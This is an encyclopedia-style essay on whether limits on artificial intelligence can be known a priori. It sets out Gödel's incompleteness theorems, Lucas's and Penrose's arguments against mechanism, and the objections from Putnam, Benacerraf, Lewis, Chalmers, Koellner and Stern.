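# Can limits on artificial intelligence be known in advance?

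## What it would mean to set a limit in advance

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the project of getting machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them. Since the late 1940s, philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have argued over whether some of these things are impossible for any machine, and whether anyone can know that by reasoning alone, before engineers build and test the machines. Several of the arguments start from theorems of mathematical logic, and others from a view of what human minds are like. If any of them works, AI has a limit that better hardware and more money cannot remove.

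The British philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that no machine could be a complete model of the mind, because every machine misses some truth of arithmetic that a person can see. Yet Lucas also granted that "there is no a priori bound to human ingenuity" that would stop people from making a replica of a human being which no formal system (roughly, no fixed set of axioms and rules) could represent. He said such a replica would not count as a machine. The two claims are compatible only because Lucas uses "machine" in a narrow sense, which leaves it unclear whether AI belongs with the machines or with the replicas.

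### Knowing something a priori

On a standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge*, a belief is justified a priori if its justification is independent of experience, apart from whatever experience a person needs to grasp the concepts involved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* gives the stock contrast between knowing that all bachelors are unmarried, which requires only knowing the language, and knowing whether it is raining, which requires somebody to look. An a priori limit on AI is therefore a bound on what any AI could do, based on arguments from logic, mathematics or concepts rather than on trials of actual systems.

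Most pessimism about machines is a forecast that a new machine could prove wrong, whereas an a priori limit should hold for any future machine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) collected things that people said a machine would never do, such as fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience, or do something really new. People seldom supported these claims. Turing thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow job and very short of memory. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English.

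Some limits set in advance do survive. In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann wrote that they expected someone to find a systematic method for deciding whether any given formula of basic logic is provable. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing, working separately, showed that no such method exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) recounts that Hilbert and Ackermann cut the sentence from their 1938 edition. Logicians call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable, as this one is, when no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. People therefore knew of this limit on general-purpose electronic computers before such computers existed.

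A priori reasoning can also go wrong. Kant thought it certain that every event has a cause, but many physicists now believe that some subatomic events are random. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more useful for thinking about AI. No experiment will overturn the fact that two plus two is four, but two quarts of water poured into two quarts of carbon tetrachloride do not make four quarts. The arithmetic is right, but it is a mistake to assume that the volumes of any two liquids add the same way, even though that sounds almost as certain.

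### Four kinds of limit

People use "limit" for at least four different things, and it is easy to prove one of them and announce another.

A universal limit holds for every possible reasoner. For example, no human or machine can write a finite binary numeral whose square is exactly 2, because there isn't one. Limits like this don't put machines at a disadvantage to people.

A machine-only limit applies to machines but not to humans. Lucas claimed to have found one, and most people probably mean this kind of limit when they ask whether AI has limits.

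A design limit applies to one program or one type of machine, and it no longer applies when engineers build a different one. Turing conceded that logic establishes limits of this kind, because any particular digital computer will answer some questions wrongly or not at all. Another computer may answer the same questions correctly.

A practical limit is a limit on what people can build and run with the time and materials available. William Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, gives the example of chess. A program could in principle play perfectly by listing every possible game and working backwards from the endings, but the full list would need more space and time than the universe has. Computers still play excellent chess because they solve the easier problem of finding a move that is good enough. Practical limits are only partly a priori. The limit on perfect chess depends on the number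 of possible games, which is a matter of mathematics, but also on the size of the universe, which has to be found by observation.

The most common mistake is to infer a machine-only limit from a design limit. "For every machine there is a question it fails on" (∀M ∃q, in logical notation) is a much weaker statement than "there is a question that every machine fails on" (∃q ∀M). Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Lucas used this comparison and was careful to claim only the weaker statement, which he thought was enough because he was arguing against the idea that some single machine could match a mind.

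### Performance and understanding

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". This requirement is about the machine's inner life, so no sonnet, however good, could show that a machine met it. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that other people think either.

Limits on performance are separate from limits on understanding or consciousness. Rapaport points out that a program that composes in the style of Bach is really writing music, good or bad, and not just simulating it. A machine might feel nothing and still pass every exam it was given. The dispute over a priori limits is mainly about performance. Understanding matters only when an argument depends on it, as in the claim that a machine without understanding must eventually make a mistake that a person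 would not.

### Formal systems and Turing machines

A formal system consists of axioms and of rules for deriving new statements from old ones, all of them exact enough that a machine could check whether a supposed proof really is one. Douglas Hofstadter devised a toy example with a single axiom, the string MI, and four rules:

- If a string ends in I, add a U at the end.
- Double everything after the M.
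- Replace any III with a U.
- Delete any UU.

Doubling turns MI into MII and then into MIIII. Replacing three of the I's gives MUI, so MUI is a theorem of the system.

A short proof shows that MU is not a theorem. The axiom contains one I. Doubling a number that is not a multiple of three, or subtracting three from it, never produces a multiple of three. The two remaining rules do not change the number of I's. MU contains no I's, and zero is a multiple of three, so no derivation, however long, can reach MU.

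A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. A system that proved both "7 is prime" and "7 is not prime" would be inconsistent, and in ordinary logic it would prove every other statement too, which would make it useless. A system is sound if it proves only truths. Consistency is the weaker property. Turing imagined a machine that only types "0 = 1" again and again. It never contradicts itself, because it types nothing else, but everything it types is false.

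A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited time and memory. It moves along an endless tape of squares, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and a finite table of instructions determines what it does next. To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, for example, the machine moves right until it finds a blank square, writes a stroke there and stops. Turing modelled it on the clerks employed as "computers" to do calculations. He also described a universal machine that can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it on the tape. This became the logical blueprint for the digital computer. A Turing machine can compute every function that an ordinary computer can, whatever software the computer runs.

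In the mid-1930s, Church and Turing each proposed what logicians now call the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person with paper and pencil could follow to an answer in finitely many steps, without insight or ingenuity. For example, a clerk can use a truth table to test whether "p or not p" is always true by checking the case where p is true and the case where p is false. Logicians generally accept the thesis, though Turing thought that every argument for it came down to an appeal to intuition.

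The thesis is about what a person can calculate by rote, not what a machine can do, a distinction the logician Robin Gandy made explicit in 1980. Many writers have taken it to mean that no machine can outdo a Turing machine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a plain mistake. A hypothetical machine might take one moment over its first step, half a moment over the next, then a quarter, and so on. Within two moments it would have taken infinitely many steps, and it could report whether any given program would eventually stop or run for ever, which no Turing machine can do for all programs. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and perhaps nobody ever could, but the obstacle would be physics and not logic. Whether the laws of physics allow any machine to go beyond Turing's is still an open question.

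### The common form of the arguments

Arguments for a machine-only limit differ a good deal in their subject matter and hardly at all in their skeleton:

1. The theorem, or a thesis about minds: nothing that fits a certain description can do a certain thing.
2. The linking premise: every possible AI fits that description.
3. The exemption premise: humans do not fit it, or the task calls for something that lies outside it.

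Lucas uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic has some statements it can neither prove nor refute. His linking premise is that a machine is essentially "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". His exemption premise is that people can see the truth of a statement that the system cannot prove.

Hofstadter's toy system shows that a valid theorem can fail to yield a limit on AI that humans escape, because that conclusion also depends on other premises. The system's four rules provably cannot turn MI into MU. Suppose somebody concludes that no AI can ever get from MI to MU, though a person can. The linking premise would be that every AI has those four rules and no others, which is false of any program that can take on a fifth rule, such as "replace I with U", and so produce MU in one step. Even if the linking premise were true, the exemption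 premise would fail, because a person cannot reach MU either without breaking the four rules, which changes the task.

With real theorems, the linking premise is harder to judge, partly because it is never mathematical. As Rapaport observes, cognition is an informal notion, so nothing can be proved about it until someone formalizes the relevant part, and critics can always dispute the formalization. A proof that AI can do everything a mind can would face the same problem.

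A Turing machine can compute whatever a digital computer can, but that doesn't quite settle the matter, even for digital computers. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, where a part breaks or misfires, from errors of conclusion, where a working machine outputs something false. He noted that a computer that draws conclusions from experience should be expected to make errors of conclusion sometimes. Even though it follows its program exactly, the statements it produces about arithmetic may contradict one another, in which case a theorem about consistent systems does not apply to them.

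Lucas protected his linking premise by definition. He wrote that any system able to answer the question that Gödel's theorem raises for it would not be a machine "within the meaning of the act", and that whoever built it would have created a mind. This definition makes the premise nearly useless to someone who wants to know what engineers can build. Hui (2021), in *On the Limit of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether the definition of AI might already imply its limit, and Lucas's definition of "machine" clearly does imply one.

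People have doubted the exemption premise from the start. Turing accepted that any particular machine has limits, but he remarked that the claim that the human intellect has none of the same kind "has only been stated, without any sort of proof". Lucas tried to supply an argument for it eleven years later.

A more recent objection to the linking premise is based on plasticity, the capacity of an intelligence to change its own form (its methods, its program, even the material it runs on) and not only its stored information. If an AI can change its form in this way, a description that fits it today may not fit it next year, and a theorem about everything that fits the description may no longer apply.

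## Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument against machine minds

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about what formal systems can prove. Lucas used them to attack mechanism, the thesis that some Turing machine could match the mathematical output of an idealized human mind that has unlimited time and never tires. Lucas was the first to set out the argument at length and reply to objections. Gödel had drawn a more cautious either-or conclusion in a 1951 lecture, and the physicist Roger Penrose later gave the argument a new form.

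### What Gödel proved

Let F be any formal system that contains the usual axioms of arithmetic, known as Peano's axioms.

- First incompleteness theorem: if F is consistent, there is a sentence G of arithmetic that F cannot prove. If F is also ω-consistent, F cannot prove the negation of G either.
- Second incompleteness theorem: if F is consistent, F cannot prove Con(F), a sentence of arithmetic that expresses F's own consistency.

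The extra condition, ω-consistency (read "omega-consistency"), rules out one odd kind of failure. A system fails it by proving that some number has a certain property while also proving, one number at a time, that 0 lacks the property, that 1 lacks it, that 2 lacks it, and so on. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed how to do without this condition, using a slightly different sentence that a consistent F can neither prove nor refute.

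Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, sketches the proof of Gödel's theorem. The proof begins by giving every formula a number. Suppose the symbol 0 gets the number 1 and the symbol = gets 2. The formula 0 = 0 then corresponds to the list 1, 2, 1, and raising the first three primes to those powers gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from 90. A proof is a list of formulas, and it gets a number by the same sort of method.

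Once the formulas have numbers, checking a proof is a calculation, and F contains enough arithmetic to do it. F therefore has a formula B(m, n) that means "m is the number of a proof, in F, of the formula with number n". F can prove B(m, n) whenever it is true and refute it whenever it is false.

Gödel then constructed a sentence G that means "there is no number x such that B(x, g)", where g is the number of G. G specifies g by describing a calculation that produces it, instead of writing the number out in full. So G is an ordinary statement about whole numbers, and it is true exactly when F has no proof of G.

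Suppose F proves G. The proof has some number m, and F can then prove B(m, g), because checking a proof is a calculation. B(m, g) implies that there is a number x such that B(x, g), which is the negation of G, so F would prove both G and its negation. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and since that is what G means, G is true. If F is ω-consistent, it cannot prove the negation of G either, because it can prove of each number that it is not the number of a proof of G.

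This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside F, so F can prove "if Con(F), then G". If F could also prove Con(F), it could prove G, which only an inconsistent F can do. So a consistent F cannot prove Con(F), which is the second theorem. The sentence "if Con(F), then G" also matters for Lucas's argument, because it shows how far a machine can follow Gödel's reasoning about itself.

### The argument and the game

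Lucas argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a finite stock of types of operation and starting assumptions, so the statements of arithmetic that it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. A machine that models a human mind must be consistent and able to do elementary arithmetic.
3. By the first incompleteness theorem, such a machine cannot produce its own Gödel sentence G as true.
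4. A human mind can see that G is true.
5. So the mind can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the mind.
6. The same goes for any other machine that anybody proposes, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Adding randomness to the machine does not affect the argument. Lucas imagined a machine that makes choices by counting how many radium atoms have decayed in the last half-minute. If it chooses only among valid steps, everything it produces is still a theorem of F. If it also chooses invalid steps, it will "prove" falsehoods, so it is not a plausible model of a mathematician.

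Lucas presented the last step of the argument as a game. The mechanist first names a specific machine, and Lucas replies with its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may then add that sentence to the machine as a new axiom, but this makes a different machine with its own Gödel sentence, which Lucas gives as the next reply. Looking back on the debate in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) called the refutation of a particular machine a "hard negative argument" and the claim that some such refutation will always be available a "hand-waving positive argument".

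Lucas's argument is about what a mind could do, not what any person has done. In 1983 the philosopher D. Boyer pointed out that a person's lifetime output is finite, so some machine could reproduce all of it. Lucas agreed that "when I am dead it will be easy to outwit me", but he thought a model of a living mind must also cover what it might still do. That seems fair, though it means the argument is about an idealized person.

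### People make mistakes too

Turing had considered this kind of argument in 1950, using a theorem of his own that applies directly to computers. Suppose a computer is given a description of some machine and asked whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question. If the machine described is related to the computer in a certain way, the computer will either answer wrongly or never answer. Turing admitted that this gives people a feeling of superiority, but he did not attach much importance to it, because people often give wrong answers themselves, and answering a question that one computer cannot answer shows superiority only over that computer.

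Lucas replied that he was asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are better. To show that they differ, it is enough for a mind to beat each machine separately, even on a trivial question. He is right about that, but he assumes that the mind can beat every machine, including one that is as good at arithmetic as the mind is. People make mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

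People may also have blind spots of the same kind as the machine's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes a sentence that C. Whiteley put forward in 1962: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so the sentence is true, and anyone except Lucas can consistently say so. The parallel isn't exact, because the sentence is in English and asserting something is a much vaguer idea than proving something in F. But it does suggest that a person can see the truth of a machine's Gödel sentence because the person is outside the machine, and another machine could be outside it too.

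### Knowing that the machine is consistent

Hilary Putnam objected to the premise that a mind can see that G is true. He raised the objection with Lucas in person and published it in 1960, and the logician George Boolos later called it the classic reply to arguments like Lucas's. Given a formal system F, a person can prove "if F is consistent, then G", but F can prove that as well. To conclude G, the person must also know that F is consistent, and Gödel's theorems give no reason to think that people can know this about a system complicated enough to represent a human mind.

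People have good evidence that some systems are consistent. Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, a talk from 1996, cites Gerhard Gentzen's proof that Peano's axioms are consistent. Gentzen had to use principles from outside Peano arithmetic, so the proof is only as trustworthy as those principles. Experts have also been wrong about consistency. In June 1902 Gottlob Frege received a letter from Bertrand Russell that derived a contradiction in the system on which Frege had based arithmetic. Lucas's notes quote the logician Martin Davis's remark that Curry, Church, Quine and Rosser all proposed serious systems that turned out to be inconsistent. If logicians of that rank missed inconsistencies in a page or two of axioms, it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether a mind is consistent by looking at its program.

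Lucas thought he could establish that the machine was consistent without examining it. In *Satan stultified*, a 1968 reply, Lucas (2003) argued that the mechanist supplies this missing premise by claiming that a certain machine is equivalent to Lucas, since no inconsistent machine could be. Lucas can therefore ask the mechanist whether the machine can prove its Gödel sentence. If the answer is yes, the machine is inconsistent and would also prove that 2 and 2 make 5. If the answer is no, the machine is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. Its Gödel sentence is then true, and Lucas can assert it.

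The mechanist can say "I don't know" when asked whether the machine is consistent. Lucas found that answer suspicious from someone who claimed to know the machine well enough to equate it with Lucas's mind. But people can know that two things are equivalent without knowing everything about either. For example, a person can be sure that two copies of a long program will behave the same way on the same inputs without knowing whether the program will ever print a contradiction.

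The reply also requires Lucas to be consistent and to know that he is. Putnam had suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Lucas granted that people contradict themselves, but he called these lapses "mistakes rather than set policies". He argued that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people who notice a contradiction withdraw one side of it. If arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent, mathematicians would rebuild it, as they rebuilt set theory after Russell found a contradiction in it.

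All this shows that people try to be consistent, but not that they succeed. Lucas came close to saying so in 1968, when he described belief in one's own consistency as partly a decision and, in the end, "an act of faith". Perhaps nobody can think without assuming that their thinking is basically in order, but that assumption could still be false. If it is, the Gödel sentence that Lucas asserts based on it may be false too.

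### Machines that correct themselves

If people may correct their mistakes, machines should be allowed to as well. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that provisionally adopts unproved statements as axioms, such as Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes), and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas objected that the machine might adopt the negation of its Gödel sentence. That negation is false but never leads to a contradiction, so the machine would keep it and be consistent but unsound. He added that if the machine chooses its new axioms by careful rules, those rules are part of its formal system, and Gödel's theorem applies to the enlarged system.

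Lucas notes in a footnote that this last step works only if the added formulas form a "recursively enumerable" class, meaning that some program could list them all. The formulas that a self-correcting machine adopts and never drops need not form such a class. For example, a machine could declare of every computer program that it will run forever, and take the declaration back if it sees the program stop. A program could list everything the machine ever declares, but many of those declarations are false. The declarations it never takes back are all true, but no program can list exactly those, because such a list would give a general method for telling which programs stop, and Turing proved that there is none.

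This machine is an ordinary Turing machine, yet the statements it permanently accepts are not the theorems of any formal system. Its weakness is that nobody can tell which of its statements it will keep. People have the same weakness, since their textbooks contain some claims that later mathematicians will withdraw. So Lucas is using two standards if he judges people by their corrected views and machines by everything they print. If he judges both by their corrected views, his premise that a machine's output is always the set of theorems of a formal system is false.

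### Not knowing which machine one is

Benacerraf granted Lucas a good deal in order to find out what Gödel's theorems really imply about minds. Suppose that there is a machine W about which three things are true:

- Lucas can prove that W contains basic arithmetic.
- Lucas can prove that everything W proves is something he can prove too.
- W can prove everything that Lucas can prove, along with whatever follows from it by logic.

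Benacerraf assumed that Lucas can prove only truths. Truths never contradict each other, so Lucas's theorems are consistent, and Lucas can give this proof himself. He can also prove that W's theorems are among his own, so he can prove that W is consistent. But W can prove everything that Lucas can, so W can prove its own consistency. W is then inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem, and so are Lucas's theorems, because they include W's. This contradicts the assumption that Lucas can prove only truths.

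So the three statements about W cannot all be true. Lucas concluded that W cannot prove everything he can, and therefore that he is not a machine. Benacerraf noticed that Lucas could just as consistently give up the claim that he can prove that W's theorems are among his own. Lucas might be W, with a program so complicated that he could never recognise it as his. Benacerraf wrote, "If I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one." Having a copy of the program would not help Lucas unless he could also establish that he can prove everything it proves.

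Lucas objected to this on two grounds. He thought that a mechanist who says "you are a machine" and won't say which has said nothing. He also thought the position incoherent, because the mechanist claims that Lucas is some machine even though Lucas can refute the claim that he is any particular one. Neither objection is convincing. Someone who has never had a genome test can sensibly believe that their DNA is one definite sequence of letters, and the belief has plenty of content. Lucas can refute the claim that he is a given machine only if he can establish that the machine is consistent, and Benacerraf's point is that he might be unable to do this for the machine he actually is.

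In his 1996 talk, Lucas added that all the mathematicians in the world, and computers too, could help him work through the machine's program and find its Gödel sentence. That task is long but routine once the program is known, and a machine can do it. But Lucas would still have no way of knowing that the program is consistent, and Putnam's objection applies to a committee as much as to one person.

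In an appendix, Benacerraf pointed out a problem with his own more modest conclusion. Let K be the sentence "Lucas cannot prove K", and assume again that whatever Lucas can prove is true. If he could prove K, then K would be true, and he could not prove it. So he cannot prove K. But that is a proof of K, and Lucas can follow it as well as anyone, so he can prove K after all. The contradiction comes from using an informal notion of proof, with no fixed rules, and assuming that whatever is proved this way is true. It does not involve machines. Lucas avoided the word "prove" here and wrote of what he could "produce as true", but he gave no rules for that either.

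### How much arithmetic Lucas can do

In *Lucas against Mechanism*, a short paper from 1969, David Lewis (2003) tried to describe exactly what Lucas would have to be able to do to outdo every machine. He began with Peano's axioms and the ordinary rules of logic and added one more rule. If a set of sentences is the possible output of some machine, the new rule lets us infer from them the sentence expressing their consistency. The rule never leads from truths to a falsehood, because sentences that are all true must be consistent. Lewis called everything that follows from the axioms by these rules "Lucas arithmetic".

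No Turing machine has exactly Lucas arithmetic as its output. If one did, the new rule would yield a sentence expressing the consistency of that output. That sentence would itself belong to Lucas arithmetic, so by the second incompleteness theorem Lucas arithmetic would be inconsistent. A mind that could produce all of Lucas arithmetic would therefore not be a machine, and Lewis thought that to this extent Lucas had a point his critics had missed.

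But Lucas has given no reason to believe that he can produce all of Lucas arithmetic. Some of its proofs are infinitely long. Even the finite ones are hard to check, because checking whether the new rule applies requires knowing whether a given set of sentences is the complete output of a given machine. A general method for deciding that would also decide whether any given Turing machine ever stops, which is impossible. So Lucas can go beyond Peano's axioms and still be a machine, as long as there is some part of Lucas arithmetic that he never produces.

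In his 1970 reply, in *Lucas against Mechanism*, Lucas (2003) said that he needed only one theorem against one machine, provided that the mechanist has to name the machine first. His argument then depends on the mechanist going first, and Lewis (1979), in *Lucas Against Mechanism II*, took this seriously. If Lucas produces a Gödel sentence only after someone has accused him of being machine M, then his output depends on what people say to him, and a machine's output can depend on that too. M might respond to the accusation "you are M" by adding a Gödel sentence to what it would have said anyway.

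The Gödel sentence might express the consistency of M's output when nobody has accused it of anything. If Lucas is M, that sentence is true, since Lucas's ordinary arithmetic is true. But M can produce the sentence without contradicting itself, because the sentence is about M's smaller, earlier output, so Lucas has done nothing that M cannot do. Alternatively, the sentence might express the consistency of all M's output after the accusation, including the sentence itself. M cannot consistently produce this one, but Lucas has no good argument that it is true, because he would have to assume it to show that the larger output is consistent. Lewis concluded that Lucas may be a machine of either sort or not a machine, and that his argument does not settle which.

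The objections to Lucas's argument have more in common than he allowed, though he took some comfort from his critics' disagreement about where he had gone wrong. Putnam, Benacerraf and Lewis all found that Lucas needs to know that a machine is consistent when the machine may be his equal, and that Gödel's theorems do not give him this knowledge. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, reports that almost every logician who has written about the argument has rejected it. The objections show only that Lucas has not ruled out the possibility that people are machines.

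### What Lucas allowed engineers to build

Even if Lucas's argument worked, it would put little practical limit on what engineers could build. Lucas expected that people would be able to build machines to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and that machines might do better than human minds in nearly every respect. He argued that no machine could produce its own Gödel sentence as true, but admitted that this was a trivial failing. A machine with that one gap could still do almost any job that people are paid for.

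At the end of his 1961 paper, Lucas refused to call anything that gets the Gödel question right a machine, but he accepted that such a thing might be built. Turing had compared minds to an atomic pile, in which little happens below a critical size and a great deal happens above it. Lucas agreed that something similar might be true of machines, and that a very complicated one might begin to do intelligent things that nobody could have predicted from its parts. People could then bring minds into the world either by having children or by "constructing very, very complicated systems of, say, valves and relays". Whatever a system was made of and whoever had made it, Lucas counted it as a machine only if its behaviour followed from the workings of its parts, and if each part's behaviour was either fixed in advance or selected at random from a fixed list of operations.

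In 1970 Lucas repeated that a thing made of wires, wheels and valves would have a mind of its own if it reasoned soundly but not mechanically. By 1996 some AI researchers were objecting that they now worked with connectionist systems, which are networks of simple units that learn from examples, and no longer with anything like Turing machines. Lucas did not dispute this, and reminded them that he had always allowed for a mind made of silicon. He was arguing against a theory of how minds work, and wanted to show that "one very widely accepted schema of explanation is unavailable".

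Lucas therefore concludes that nothing a formal system fully represents can be a complete model of a mind. This limits what people can build only if a formal system fully represents everything they could ever build, and Lucas refused to assume that. He did quote with approval a remark that nobody knows of a physical process that could make a device more powerful than a Turing machine. But the remark describes only the physics known at the time, and Lucas's own view implies a counterexample, since human parents produce bodies with minds that no formal system represents.

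His choice of valves and relays is awkward, though, because they are the parts of an early digital computer. A Turing machine can imitate any circuit made of them, however large or complicated, if it receives the same inputs. So if Lucas's argument is sound, no such circuit could pass his test while working as designed, and the artificial mind he described would need parts of some other kind. If such a circuit did pass, the natural conclusion would be that the argument was wrong, but Lucas would conclude that the circuit had never been a machine. If "machine" is used that way, engineers cannot find out whether the limit applies to their design until they build it and test it.

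## Penrose's second argument and what logic can settle

In a 1951 lecture, ten years before Lucas's paper, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems than Lucas did and came much closer to proving it. He argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no humanly possible proof can settle, or both. Philosophers now call this Gödel's disjunction. Gödel, who was usually cautious in his claims, called it a "mathematically established fact".

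### Gödel's disjunction

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), the philosopher Peter Koellner explains the disjunction with three sets of sentences. F contains the sentences a particular formal system can prove, K contains those an idealized human mind could prove, and T contains those that are true. Both sides of the debate assume that K contains only truths.

Suppose the idealized mind is a machine, so that K equals some F. Then F contains only truths, so it is consistent, and the sentence Con(F) that expresses its consistency is true. By the second incompleteness theorem, F cannot prove Con(F), so the mind cannot prove it either, and the mind cannot refute it because it is true. So if the mind is a machine, there is at least one truth of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor refute, however long it works.

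Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that no mathematical truth is beyond it, but he did not think he could prove either claim. He accepted that the mind might be a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning", and that it would then mistake this inability for a sign that it had no limits.

He also thought that both alternatives counted against materialism. If the mind is not a machine, it cannot be just the brain, which seemed to him to be a finite machine made of neurons. If some truths are beyond all proof, mathematics cannot be a human invention, because a creator "necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". The second inference is weak, because people often write computer programs without being able to tell whether they will ever stop.

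The proof of the disjunction is short because it takes K for granted, but K is an odd set that contains logical truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Boolos complained that it is not obvious what it means to say that a mind is a Turing machine. Avron disputes that logicians have reached a consensus on the disjunction, and lists Boolos, Stewart Shapiro and Timothy Williamson among the disjunction's critics. Koellner also has doubts about the terms of the debate, but he accepts them for the sake of argument to see what follows.

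### A machine that cannot tell which machine it is

To do this, Koellner uses a formal system called EAT, which adds principles about truth and about K to ordinary arithmetic. The principles for K are generous:

- K contains every truth of basic logic.
- If K contains a sentence A and also "if A, then B", it contains B.
- Everything in K is true.
- If the mind can prove A, it can also prove that it can prove A.

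Koellner deliberately grants the mind generous powers, because this should make it easier for someone like Lucas to show that the mind outdoes every machine.

The logician William Reinhardt showed in the 1980s that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. He also showed that EAT is consistent with the claim that the mind is some Turing machine. In 2000 Timothy Carlson showed that EAT is consistent even with the claim that the mind can prove it is some Turing machine. But EAT does rule out the mind proving that it is a particular machine. Similarly, someone can know that one of the tickets in a lottery will win without knowing which one.

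Benacerraf had suggested that Lucas might be a machine without being able to find out which one. Reinhardt's result shows that this is consistent with all four principles, so those principles alone cannot prove that the mind is not a machine.

Lucas would need some further principle, for example that an idealized mind can tell whether any given formal system is consistent. Koellner's example is ordinary arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an extra axiom. This system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether it was. A mind that could tell whether any given system is consistent could also decide whether any given computer program runs forever. No Turing machine can do that, so anyone who grants the mind this ability has already assumed that it is not a machine.

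### Penrose's argument of 1994

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose used an argument much like Lucas's in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he added a new one, which most reviewers missed. As Penrose (1996) restated it in a reply to critics, it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use. Penrose shortens this to "I am F".
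2. Mathematical proof is sound. So if I am F, then F is sound.
3. Let F′ be the system that results from adding "I am F" to F as an axiom. If I am F, the new axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. I have just proved "if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true". If I am F, then F can prove whatever I can, so F can prove this too.
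6. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so it can take one more step and prove its own Gödel sentence. This contradicts step 4.
7. So I am not F. The same reasoning works for any other formal system.

Penrose's second argument improves on Lucas's. Putnam had objected that people may be unable to tell whether a complicated system is consistent, but Penrose does not have to examine F. He supposes that he is F and, because he trusts mathematical proof, infers that F is sound.

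In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) thought the argument free of the obvious flaws in earlier versions. Earlier in his book, Penrose had claimed that people could check F's axioms and rules one at a time. Chalmers replied that a neural network or a brain simulation does not come divided into axioms and rules. Logicians can construct an equivalent set, but its rules may be as hard to understand as the original program. The new argument avoids this problem, but Chalmers found a deeper one in Penrose's confidence that his own reasoning is sound.

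Suppose a reasoner, Ann, who may or may not be a machine, is completely certain that her beliefs are consistent. Gödel's method produces a sentence S that is true exactly when Ann does not believe S. If Ann believed S, she would notice that she believed it, and she would also infer from S that she did not, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. Ann can follow this reasoning, so she knows that if her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe S. She is certain that they are consistent, so she concludes that she does not believe S. But S is true under exactly that condition, so she now believes S, which makes her beliefs inconsistent.

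Chalmers, who credits the central idea to Daryl McCullough, assumes only that Ann can do arithmetic, notices what she believes and knows that she draws simple inferences. He never assumes that she is a machine. So her certainty that she is consistent is enough to produce the contradiction, and Penrose rejected the wrong premise when he concluded that he was not F.

Penrose replied that a reasoner can trust itself if it limits what it asserts. He considered only statements that some particular computation never stops. Goldbach's conjecture is one, because it amounts to the claim that a program searching for a counterexample would never stop. Penrose imagined a reasoner that asserts all the true statements of this kind and nothing else. It can privately believe, without contradiction, that everything it asserts is true, because Chalmers's sentence S is not a statement of the permitted kind.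 The reasoner is not a computer, since no computer could identify all those truths.

The reply does show that trusting oneself can be harmless, but it is much less clear that Penrose's own argument still works under the restriction. The argument requires "I am F" to be an axiom and the conditional in step 5 to be something F can prove, yet neither is a statement about whether a computation stops.

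### Paradox

Johannes Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, reconstructed the argument line by line to identify its assumptions. It needs two principles about the idealized mind: whatever the mind can prove is true, and the mind can prove whatever is derived in the course of the argument. John Myhill in 1960 and Richard Montague in 1963 showed that, given a little arithmetic, these principles contradict each other when "the mind can prove" applies to sentences about what the mind can prove. Contradictory principles imply everything, so these would also show that the mind is a machine. EAT avoids the contradiction only because the paradoxical sentences can't be written in its language.

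Stern considered restricting the two principles to sentences of arithmetic, which is close to what Penrose had proposed. This removes the contradiction, but it also blocks the steps to the soundness of F′ and to the claim that the mind can prove the conditional. Stern then restated the principles in terms of truth, which led to a relative of the Liar paradox, the puzzle about the sentence "this sentence is not true". He concluded that the argument is incoherent.

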